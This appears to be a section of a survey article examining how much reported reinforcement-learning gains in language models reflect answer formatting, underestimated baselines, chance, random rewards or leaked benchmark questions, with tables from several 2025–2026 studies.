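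## How much of a reported gain is answer format, a weak baseline or chance?

Multiple-choice and mathematics tests need no judge, but a program still has to extract the answer from the model's output. Part of any rise in the score can therefore come from the model formatting its answers so that the program can find them.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much of a gain can arise this way. Lyu had base models and their trained versions answer the same questions, then scored the stored outputs twice, first with answer extractors copied from public evaluation code and then with Lyu's own extractor. Lyu's extractor accepts an answer stated either in the text or inside an answer box, a typesetting command that draws a frame around the final answer. The format gain is the gain under the first scoring minus the gain under the second.

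On a question about a runner's average speed from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science, Qwen2.5-7B ended its answer with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." SimpleRL-Zoo, which was trained from that model with RLVR, put the letter B in a box. Both answers are right, but an extractor that reads only boxes gives the first no credit. Over 500 questions, the gain from training was 30.6 points with that extractor and 9.8 with Lyu's extractor. The other 20.8 points, or 68% of the 30.6-point gain, came from answer format.

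Even a gain of 9.8 points is probably too high. Lyu's extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's responses, compared with 7 of the trained model's. In 43 of those 56, a third extractor, from the Qwen2.5-Math project, found the right answer, usually an option copied out on its own line. With that extractor, the gain was 1.0 point.

Lyu repeated the comparison on ARC-Challenge, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. The average gain was 22.5 points with the copied extractors and 4.0 with Lyu's, so 82% of the reported gain came from answer format. Among responses with a readable answer, 30% from the base models contained a box, compared with 67% from the trained models.

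Lyu's own extractor could have been biased, so two language models read 2,720 of the responses and a third settled their disagreements. None of the three was shown the correct answer or which model had written the response. The format share was 77% based on their readings, which no person checked.

The 82% applies to one combination of models, prompts and extractors. All four trained models came from the SimpleRL project, and three pairs built on Qwen models accounted for nearly all of the reported gain. Lyu wrote the prompts and used the box-reading extractors on benchmarks where the projects that produced those extractors do not use them. With the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, which also reads letters in the text, the share was 56%.

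For a larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, the format share was only 2%. When prompted to box its answers, the larger base model already did so 99% of the time, so training could improve the format very little. The pair also differs from the others in its training recipe and developer, so size may not explain the low share.

### Format gains in mathematics

Lyu found that answer format accounted for almost none of the gain on MATH-500 and GSM8K when extractors read only boxed answers. Both versions of each model already boxed about 96% of their readable answers, and the average gain was 9.7 points with the copied extractors and 9.6 with Lyu's. Yin and colleagues likewise attribute their MATH-500 gains to fewer reasoning errors, based on an error analysis.

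But format can account for a large gain in mathematics if the test requires a layout that the base model rarely uses. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, trained four small models on GSM8K and asked them to write the final number after four hash signs. A strict extractor read only the number after that marker. A lenient one used the last number in the response if the marker was missing.

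| Model | Strict score before (%) | Strict score after (%) | Strict gain (points) | Lenient gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 11.1 | 75.4 | +64.3 | +4.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct | 10.2 | 41.5 | +31.3 | +5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.7 | 91.6 | +13.9 | −0.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 65.6 | 85.4 | +19.8 | +4.1 |

Human annotators estimated that the smallest Qwen model gained between 2 and 5 points in correct answers. They read too few responses to prove any gain, but enough to show that the strict extractor had overstated it by at least 34 points. When Chang and colleagues stopped requiring the marker for a reward, the gain measured by the strict extractor fell from 62.7 points to 7.3, averaged over three runs.

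Format can also make a trained model look worse. Chang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to put its answers in boxes, then asked it to use the hash signs instead. Before training, it used them in 95% of its responses. In four of five training runs, that share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points, mostly because the model kept using boxes. A strict extractor would mark those answers wrong even when they were right.

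### Baselines that start too low

A gain also looks larger if the evaluators underestimate the base model. Chang and colleagues raised the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's strict score from 11.1% to 54.4% just by rewording the request. When they used the new wording for both the untrained and trained versions, the gain fell from 64 points to 20.

Chat templates, which add markers showing where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, can have a similar effect. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that instruction-tuned models did worse without their template, and they cite evidence that raw models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better with none. Testing a raw model and its trained version with the same template can therefore be unfair, because the trained version may have been trained with that template for hundreds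 of steps. A fairer baseline is the raw model's score with whichever prompt suits it best.

In a 2025 essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the baselines in seven widely shared papers. They compared each paper's score for the model before reinforcement learning with scores from the model's developer or from standardised tests. In most of the papers the baseline was much too low, and in several cases the trained model scored below the properly measured baseline. They suggest the causes include poor answer extraction, unsuitable sampling settings, tight length limits and prompts without worked examples.

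One of the seven papers, on rewards unrelated to correctness, reported a baseline of 49% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%, and two other teams got almost the same result. The 15-point difference is about half of the 28.8-point gain that the paper reported from training with correct answers.

That doesn't prove that half the gain was false. A reader of the essay's version on the forum LessWrong objected that a better test set-up might have raised the trained model's score by 15 points too. Chandak and colleagues agreed that someone should retest both models, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. Their narrower argument still holds, which is that if better settings can raise a score as much as training does, a rise after training is weak evidence of better reasoning.

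Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 64.3% on MATH-500 and three other trained versions of it at 76.5% to 79.4%. So RLVR can add 12 to 15 points on this test even from a properly measured baseline, though that is far less than 28.8.

### More attempts, more room and more guesses

A comparison is also unfair if the trained model gets more attempts than the base model. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each question on a single attempt. Its pass@1 is 30%, but its pass@5 is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A paper that compared the base model's pass@1 with the trained model's pass@5 could report a 53-point gain even if training had changed nothing.

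Tu and colleagues warn about such mismatches, but the retests they report mostly concern other differences. Several developers had averaged a model's accuracy over 32 or 64 attempts, which makes the estimate of pass@1 more precise without giving the model extra chances to succeed.

Giving two models the same limit on response length can still favour one of them. In Tu and colleagues' tests, the median response to an AIME 2024 problem was 16,363 tokens for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B but 9,780 for DeepScaleR, a model trained from it by reinforcement learning. A limit of 12,000 tokens would cut off more than half of the first model's responses but fewer than half of the second's. Some of DeepScaleR's lead would then come from its shorter responses, which are useful in practice, rather than from better mathematics.

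A model can also gain by guessing where it used to abstain. Suppose that on 1,000 four-option questions, it gets 600 right, gets 200 wrong and says it doesn't know the other 200. If training teaches it to guess, it will get about 50 of those last 200 right by luck. Its score will rise from 60% to about 65%, but its wrong answers will also increase, from 200 to about 350.

In an early trial with a different prompt, Lyu found a similar result on MMLU. The base model gave no readable answer to 45% of the questions, compared with 24% for the trained model. When there was a readable answer, the base model was right 55.8% of the time and the trained model 56.7%. The measured gain was still 12.4 points, because Lyu's extractor marked missing answers as wrong.

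Tu and colleagues looked for the same effect on a test of factual knowledge. In the table, "shared accuracy" is accuracy on the questions that every model in a group attempted.

| Group | Model | Questions not attempted | Shared accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14B | Instruction-tuned | 1,136 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | SFT on R1's reasoning | 102 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | Reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0 |
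| Qwen2.5, 32B | Instruction-tuned | 2,492 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | SFT on R1's reasoning | 76 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | Reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1 |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 480 | 27.5 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 81 | 34.6 |

Tu and colleagues attribute the shift from abstentions to confident errors to RLVR, but their Qwen results suggest that SFT caused it. The SFT models, tuned on R1's reasoning, already attempted nearly every question, and those trained by reinforcement learning attempted about as many. R1 attempted many more questions than V3, but it was also 7 points more accurate on the questions both attempted, so its improvement was more than extra guessing. Some of the "abstentions" may also be format failures, because Tu and colleagues counted a question as unattempted whenever they could extract no answer.

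### How much luck a short exam allows

If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of the 30 questions on an AIME, the standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 30) = 0.091

or about 9 points. Its score on a single run would usually fall anywhere between 32% and 68%. The standard error of the difference between two such models is about 13 points, so a 10-point lead after one run each means very little.

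Real models vary less from run to run, because they nearly always solve some questions and nearly always fail others. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B ten times on AIME 2024. It averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, whereas the formula above would give 8.3. Averaging ten runs reduces the uncertainty to about 1.5 points. But this reduces only the variation between runs, and the model might still score higher or lower on a different set of 30 questions.

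Hochlehnert and colleagues found that a model's AIME 2024 score could vary by up to 15 points across 20 runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the output is, also moved scores by up to 15 points.

The same model's average score differed by up to 8 points across five computer clusters. Small rounding differences between machines can change one token, which may then change the rest of the solution. Some of that spread is chance, since five averages of ten runs each would typically span about 4 points even on identical machines.

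Repeated tests of one trained model can't show whether training it again would give the same result. *What Broke & Why* (2026) works out how many training runs a claim would need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, when scores vary between training runs with standard deviation σ, each method needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ ÷ Δ)²

runs. With the 5-point standard deviation measured there, a 5-point gain needs 16 runs of each method, a 3-point gain needs 44 and a 2-point gain needs 99.

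Far fewer runs are needed when results are more stable. Chang and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B-Instruct three times and got strict scores of 85.4%, 85.1% and 86.1% on GSM8K, which has 1,319 test questions. The standard deviation is about half a point, so by the formula one run of each method is enough to detect a 2-point gain, although three runs are too few to measure the variation well.

### Which gains survived a retest

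Tu and colleagues retested released models with the same prompts, answer extractor and length limits, averaging scores over 32 attempts at each question. They also tested the models these were trained from, so the gains can be recalculated under equal conditions.

| Model | Developer's AIME 2024 score (%) | Retested score (%) | Starting model, retested (%) | Gain on AIME 2024 (points) | Gain on AIME 2025 (points) |
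|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | 46.7 | 30.9 | 31.2 | −0.2 | +0.7 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | 39.3 | 31.5 | 31.2 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.1 | 38.5 | 31.2 | +7.4 | +6.5 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B (v1) | 48.1 | 45.6 | 31.2 | +14.5 | +9.8 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 78.6 | 77.3 | 67.8 | +9.5 | +17.7 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 50.0 | 51.6 | 15.6 | +35.9 | +27.8 |

On both years' exams, four of the six gains remain and two disappear. The largest is for DAPO-Qwen-32B, the model for which Lyu found almost no gain from answer format in multiple-choice tests. When retested, the Nemotron model scored 6.4 points higher on the 2023 AMC than its developers had reported, but 8.7 points lower on Minerva, another mathematics test.

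Hochlehnert and colleagues were more critical of models that had learned to imitate R1's reasoning before reinforcement learning. They judged that only one of ten such models, DeepScaleR, had improved robustly. Two of the ten had been trained mainly to write shorter answers, so they were unlikely to gain much accuracy.

The verdict may be too harsh on at least one of the others, FastCuRL. Its score rose from 28.7% to 36.3% on AIME 2024 and from 22.3% to 27.0% on AIME 2025, which Hochlehnert and colleagues took as a sign of overfitting to the 2024 exam. But with ten runs of each model, the 4.7-point gain on AIME 2025 is more than twice its standard error. The Nemotron model, trained for longer in the ProRL work, started from the same small model as DeepScaleR and gained about twice as much on AIME 2024. Weak results from short, cheap training runs therefore don't show that reinforcement learning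 can't improve such models.

Gains from raw pretrained models held up better. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B rose from 64.6% to 83.9% on MATH-500 and from zero to 15.7% on AIME 2025. It also beat Qwen's own instruction-tuned model on five of the six tests. Raw models have the most to learn about answer format, but Hochlehnert and colleagues' extractor recognises equivalent ways of writing an answer, which should limit that part of the gain.

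Averaging many attempts was already widespread in early 2025, when the developers of 12 of the 21 models that Hochlehnert and colleagues surveyed had used at least 16 attempts per AIME question. Developers describe answer extraction less consistently. Lyu surveyed 18 recent releases and found 17 sets of multiple-choice results from outside the training subject. For at least 13 of these sets, the developers had extracted the answers from generated text, where a format gain can arise. For another three, they did not explain how they had produced the results.

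Many studies still do too few training runs. *What Broke & Why* reports that many published gains are only about 2 points, and that confirming a gain that small could take a hundred or so training runs, which almost nobody does.

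## Did leaked questions cause the gains from random rewards?

Leaked questions probably caused only part of the gains. The model in the best-known experiment, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had almost certainly seen many of the test questions during pretraining. But training also undid the effect of an unsuitable prompt and made the model write Python code more often, and either change could have raised its score without a leak. Random rewards have also raised scores on a test that is newer than the models.

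A random reward contains no information about mathematics. If it raises a model's score nearly as much as a correct reward does, the gain from the correct reward isn't enough to show that the model learned any mathematics.

### Five rewards, one model

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on contest problems with GRPO for 300 steps, changing only the reward between runs. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

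| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the reference answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
| Wrong answer | Matching an answer known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | Winning a coin flip | +21.4 |
| Format | Putting anything at all in an answer box | +13.8 |

Shao and colleagues also gave the random reward 70%, 30% and 0.1% of the time instead of 50%, and the score eventually rose by 15 to 20 points in each case. The score did not change when they never gave the reward, because GRPO learns only from differences in reward.

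Rewarding wrong answers may have helped because the reward still favoured mostly sound reasoning. The wrong answers were ones that the model itself often gave, and Shao and colleagues suggest that many were close to the right answer. This explanation doesn't apply to the random reward.

General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with most of the rewards, but Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random and wrong-answer rewards. Two versions of OLMo 2 made large gains only when they were rewarded for correct answers.

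Some of the best evidence for a leak comes from comparing two AIME exams in the same experiment. On AIME 2024, the random and wrong-answer rewards each added 10.2 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, while the correct reward added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, the imperfect rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The two exams have the same format, so learning a better answer layout should have raised both scores. But 10 points on an AIME is only three questions, and the newer exam may have been harder for the model.

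### Writing code without running it

Shao and colleagues proposed instead that training brought out a useful habit of writing Python code. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to MATH-500 contained Python code, which the model could not run. When asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, wrote 10.816653826391969 as the program's output, and gave the correct answer, 3√13. Shao and colleagues suspect that the model's pretraining data included many solutions written this way.

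The untrained model was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% of the time when it did not. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code by as much as 30.6 points, to 95.6%. If the additional code responses were as accurate as the existing ones, this increase would raise overall accuracy by about 10 points (0.306 × 32.9), roughly half of the gain from random rewards.

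Changing the prompt had a similar effect without any training. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the scores of two models that did not use code well, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (from 36.8% to 15.2%) and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B (from 41.6% to 22.2%).

Shao and colleagues also tried rewarding only responses that contained no Python. The format reward then stopped working, as their explanation predicts. The wrong-answer reward still raised the MATH-500 score as much as before, but its gains on harder tests were smaller. Training must therefore have changed something else too, and they suggest that the model learned to repeat itself less.

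The habit of writing code may depend on familiar questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when the numbers in benchmark questions changed, so it was doing more than repeating stored answers. But it stopped writing code when the same problem appeared in a different story. It may have learned a method for a particular kind of question from solutions to questions very similar to those in the test.

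In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues present the code habit as an example of a more general effect, in which GRPO strengthens whatever a model already tends to do. They now state that gains from random rewards on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Finishing a question from its first words

Wu and colleagues tested for leaks by showing a model only the beginning of each question and checking whether it wrote the rest word for word. Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the MATH-500 question about 2²⁴ described earlier from the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", then answered it correctly. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a different question from the same opening.

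The table shows how often the models completed questions exactly. The version of LiveMathBench dates from May 2025, after the release of both models.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, shown 80% (%) | Shown 60% (%) | Shown 40% (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, shown 80% (%) | Shown 60% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.8 | 54.6 | 39.2 | 17.8 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 55.4 | 42.2 | 36.1 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
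| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

A model can sometimes guess the last 20% of a question, which is often a stock phrase about how to write the answer. Guessing the last 40% is much harder, and neither model did it for any question on the two newest tests. Qwen2.5-Math-7B guessed it for more than half of the questions in MATH-500 and for six of the 30 in AIME 2024.

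It could also answer some questions when shown only part of them. Averaged over 16 attempts, its AIME 2024 score was 18.3% with the full questions and 14.2% with only the first 40% of each. On AIME 2025, the score fell from 6.9% to zero. Most of the model's AIME 2024 score therefore seems to have come from memory. On MATH-500, it answered 31.0% of the questions correctly when shown 40% of the text and 68.5% when shown all of it.

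These results are very strong evidence that Qwen2.5's pretraining data contained the questions and, in many cases, their solutions. But a model pretrained on a test's questions can still improve on that test for other reasons.

### Arithmetic that nobody had seen

To find out whether random rewards work without a leak, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, which they call RandomCalculation. It combines whole numbers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, in calculations of 1 to 20 steps. One five-step problem is

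45² − (94/6) ÷ ((76/4) ÷ (19/5) − 35³) + 81²

and its answer is about 8586.0004. A model rarely gets every decimal right, so a reward of 1 or 0 would almost always be 0. Wu and colleagues gave partial credit instead. For an answer a and a correct value b, the reward is

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| ÷ |b|, 1)

with a tiny constant added to |b| to avoid dividing by zero. An answer of 8586 earns almost the full reward. An answer of 8580 earns about 0.5, because it loses all the credit for absolute error but almost none of the credit for relative error.

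They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and tested it on another 300, then did the same with ten-step problems. With the correct reward, the model improved steadily until its average score exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced at most a small gain on the five-step problems and none on the ten-step ones. A reward that favoured wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

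Wu and colleagues conclude that leaked data, rather than strong mathematical ability, explains the gains on MATH-500. The experiment doesn't establish that, because RandomCalculation also tests a different skill. MATH-500 mostly tests whether the model can find a method, while RandomCalculation supplies the method and tests long, exact calculation. Writing code can help a model organise a solution, but a model that can't run the code still has to do the arithmetic. We would therefore also expect little gain on these problems if Shao and colleagues' explanation were correct.

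The scores are not directly comparable either. MATH-500 counts right answers, while RandomCalculation averages partial credit. A model that became more consistent in using a method it already knew might gain many points on MATH-500 but few on RandomCalculation, where it would still make small errors.

Wu and colleagues also compared the model's responses before and after training. Responses to MATH-500 changed less than responses to RandomCalculation, and they changed less with random rewards than with correct ones. They interpret this as a sign of recall. But random rewards also changed the RandomCalculation responses less than correct rewards did, and the model can't have memorised those problems. Correct rewards may simply change a model more, whether or not it has memorised the problems.

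### How much was the chat template?

Part of the MATH-500 gain came from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% with its official chat template and 72.2% without it. Shao and colleagues' model started at 49.4% and reached 70.8% after training with random rewards, roughly what the untrained model scored without the template. Training with majority-vote and correct rewards produced clearly higher scores, 76.5% and 78.5%.

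The template and leak explanations partly overlap, though. When Wu and colleagues showed the model 60% of each MATH-500 question, it gave the right answer 20.2% of the time with the template and 53.6% without it. The template evidently made memorised questions harder to recall, perhaps because it presents the fragment as a message to answer rather than a text to continue. Training that overcame the template's effect could therefore have improved recall as well as ordinary problem-solving.

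### How clipping could favour what a model already knows

If rewards are assigned by coin flip, the average update should be zero, because each kind of response is rewarded and penalised equally often. Shao et al. and Wu et al. both traced the reason it isn't to GRPO's clip, which in the usual setting removes the training signal for changing a token's probability by more than 20%.

Let the ratio be the token's new probability divided by its old one. With random rewards, the average push on the token is

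- upwards if the ratio is below 0.8
- zero if the ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2
- downwards if the ratio is above 1.2

Between the limits, upward and downward pushes cancel. Above the upper limit, the clip blocks upward pushes but lets downward ones through. Below the lower limit, it does the reverse.

For a token with an old probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6. The token can cross either one, and the clip then pushes it back, so the clip doesn't consistently favor either direction. For a token at 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so this token can cross only the lower limit, and the clip can only push it up. The same is true of every token whose old probability is above 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.83, so over many updates the clip should make likely tokens even more likely.

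Wu and colleagues found that before reinforcement learning, Qwen already assigned high probabilities to the numbers in its MATH-500 answers. For the ten-step problems in RandomCalculation, the typical probability was 0.5. They argue that clipping therefore strengthened memorised answers on MATH-500 and had little effect on RandomCalculation.

However, the clip would favour any likely token, whether it was likely because the model had memorised an answer, had a habit of writing Python or was confidently wrong. This effect is equally consistent with leaked questions and a coding habit, so we can't use it to tell which caused the gains.

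### Does clipping really cause the gains?

Researchers disagree about that too. When Shao and colleagues removed the clip, the random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain. When they repeated this training from different random seeds, some runs improved and others got worse.

In a 2025 research note, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared GRPO with two algorithms, RLOO and REBEL, whose updates should average zero when the reward is random. RLOO and REBEL left Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance unchanged, while GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. In a toy problem with two equally good choices, GRPO drifted towards whichever had been more likely at the start. So GRPO seems to have the predicted bias, but its effect on a language model's score may depend heavily on the random seed.

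Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that clipping does not cause the gains from random rewards. In their random-reward runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens and never more than 0.2%. MATH-500 scores often rose when they trained without clipping and sometimes fell when they trained with it. They also calculated that, at their settings, the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

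Their training runs are better evidence than that calculation, which compares only sizes. A small push that always points the same way can add up over hundreds of steps, while the larger, random part of the update tends to cancel out. But performance improved without clipping, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the gains need it.

Another proposal is that clipping helps by making a model's output less varied. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies this as the consistent cause of random-reward gains and reports it in a broad set of model families. Chen and colleagues agree that clipping reduces variety. But their models' scores could also improve without clipping, when variety increased, so less varied output can't be the whole explanation.

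Chen and colleagues' own explanation is that stronger models suffer less from wrong rewards. Suppose a model writes G answers to a question and n of them are correct. A correct reward would give the correct answers a total advantage, before GRPO's final scaling, of

n × (G − n) ÷ G

and this is also the amount that they lose, on average, when the reward is random. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if fourteen are. The loss also varies less from question to question when the model is usually right, which may explain why strong models trained more smoothly.

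The formula doesn't explain why the models improved. On average, the random reward removes the entire correct signal, so correct answers have an average advantage of zero however strong the model is. A strong model has less signal to lose, but that wouldn't make it improve.

### Gains on a test newer than the models

If random rewards also work where there is no leak, leaks can't be the only cause. Chen and colleagues report one such case, using a Llama model that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Without clipping, random rewards raised its MATH-500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before training collapsed. The model also improved with clipping. The much weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains, even though it may have seen the test too.

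This shows the effect is not confined to Qwen, but it doesn't show that the effect can happen without a leak. Chen and colleagues say both the original Llama model and the model whose reasoning it imitated show signs of contamination on MATH-500. The Llama model may also have learned to finish more of its long answers within the 8,192-token limit.

*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team, used a benchmark less likely to have leaked. KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning tests, was published in October 2024, after the release of both models the team trained. Its Operation section asks a model to apply newly invented mathematical operations. Neither model could complete any of that section's questions exactly, even when shown 80% of the text.

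The team trained the models on contest problems for the mathematics test and on logic puzzles for the other tests. SynLogic, the last test in the table, contains puzzles from the same source as the training puzzles.

| Test | Model | Before (%) | Random reward (%) | Format reward (%) | Correct reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B | 40.8 | 57.5 | 55.3 | 71.0 |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5 | 26.8 | 31.5 | 38.6 |
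| KOR-Bench Operation | Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2 | 53.6 | 37.2 | 82.4 |
| KOR-Bench Operation | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.4 | 69.2 | 68.8 | 76.0 |
| KOR-Bench Logic | Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 46.4 |
| SynLogic | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5 | 10.2 | 1.5 | 42.6 |

On Operation, random rewards raised Qwen's score by 26 points and Llama's by 9. Llama's gain is weak evidence of anything beyond answer layout, because rewarding format alone raised its score almost as much. A leak of the test questions can't explain why Qwen gained much more from random rewards than from the format reward.

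The team argues that random rewards help when a model is already good at a task as measured by pass@k, which in practice means it can often solve the task in several attempts but not reliably in one. This was true of Qwen in mathematics and on Operation. On Logic, where it was weak, only the correct reward brought a large gain. SynLogic is a partial exception, since random rewards added 9 points there although the model had solved almost nothing.

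This account also fits the failure on RandomCalculation, because a model that cannot carry out ten exact steps has no reliable ability for a random reward to bring out. The account still allows leaks to play a role, since a model can become good at a test by having seen the questions. The most direct way to measure how much the leak contributed would be to compare two models that differ only in whether their pretraining data included the test questions, but none of these experiments did that.

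### What changed inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for recall in the internal workings of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They compared the model with versions that Shao and colleagues had trained using spurious rewards.

Yan and colleagues first measured perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability. During training that rewarded wrong answers, Qwen's perplexity on MATH-500 answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text, including the questions, rose. For Llama and OLMo, both rose. Yan and colleagues conclude that Qwen was learning to go straight from a question to a stored answer, and that this weakened its general command of language. The result fits that account, but answer perplexity would also fall if the model became more confident in answers it could already work out.

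Next, they copied internal signals between the two versions of the model, one layer at a time, to find which layers were responsible for the improvement. They concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of an answer, and argued that later layers adapt to the recalled signal. When they restored the original weights in parts of layers 18 to 20, the trained model's accuracy on supposedly leaked MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%.

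The weak point is that they counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That would include any question the model newly solved by writing code or avoiding repetition. The untrained model also scored 78% on this set, although by definition it had got every question wrong on an earlier attempt. Evidently it could solve most of them on another try, so much of what looks like memory unlocked by training may be ordinary variation between runs.

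Minerva raises a similar problem. Yan and colleagues treated it as contaminated because its score changed so much, and restoring the same layers cut accuracy on Minerva from 88% to 72%. But in Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4% of Minerva's questions when given the first 60% of each. Either the test missed the leak, or these layers do more than recall leaked answers.

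In a final experiment, Yan and colleagues used a detector, trained on the model's internal signals, to flag questions that had probably leaked. When a question was flagged, they halved the activity of 50 neurons in layer 19. The detector flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, and the intervention made 19 of the 128 wrong again. The detector flagged no questions on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so scores there did not change.

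If the intervention blocked recall completely and did nothing else, recall would account for about 15% of the newly solved questions. The true share could be higher, because the model may also store answers elsewhere, or lower, because disturbing 50 neurons can break solutions the model reached by reasoning. Scores on the newer tests didn't change because the detector distinguished those questions from MATH-500's, so the intervention never ran on them. Those scores therefore don't show whether the same neurons help solve new problems.

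Yan and colleagues also found that Qwen3-8B, from the next generation of models, can complete old benchmark questions. When Wu and colleagues showed models 60% of a MATH-500 question, Qwen3-4B-Base completed it exactly 21.8% of the time, Qwen3-8B-Base 32.0% and Qwen3-14B-Base 43.6%. None of them completed any AIME 2025 questions. The chat-tuned versions completed only 5% to 7% of the MATH-500 questions, but they may still have memorized the others, because they have learned to answer messages instead of continuing them.

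### Earlier results from Qwen and MATH-500

Many papers on reinforcement learning drew their conclusions mainly from Qwen models and old mathematics tests. Shao and colleagues list about ten that relied on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and retested two of the methods on other models. One trains a model to agree with its own most common answers, and the other trains it on a single example. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on Llama and OLMo.

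*Mirage or Method?* found a similar limit when it varied the subject instead of the model. Training Qwen2.5-7B on only one or two mathematics problems raised its MATH-500 score from 40.8% to between 58.7% and 65.2%, not far below the 71.0% it reached with the full training set. Training on one or two logic puzzles left its SynLogic score between 0.8% and 2.4%, while the full set raised it to 42.6%. A method that needs almost no data may therefore look powerful only because the model could already do the task.

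So a paper that reports a 20-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 has not shown that its reward taught the model anything. Comparing that reward with a random one gives a better estimate of its effect. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the correct reward added 29.1 points, which was 7.7 more than the random reward added. In *Mirage or Method?*, the difference was 13.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B. These differences estimate how much of the gain depended on marking the answers correctly, but neither is precise because the effect of random rewards varies so much between runs.

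The correct reward also produced gains that leaks can't easily explain. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 55 points on Operation and 38 on Logic, and it was the only reward that brought steady progress on RandomCalculation. Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and saw a large gain on MATH-500, but this is hard to interpret because the model has evidently memorised much of that test. Its gain of almost 29 points on AIME 2025 is much stronger evidence that it had become better at solving new problems.

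## How far can leaked or closely similar questions raise a score?

Several teams have deliberately leaked test questions into training and compared the models with matched ones that had not seen the test. Including a few copies of the test in pretraining later raised scores by roughly 2 to 4 points. Supervised fine-tuning on reworked test questions raised them by up to 22 points. Reinforcement learning on the test questions themselves added almost nothing beyond the gain from the benchmark's own training questions.

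### A leak that faded and came back

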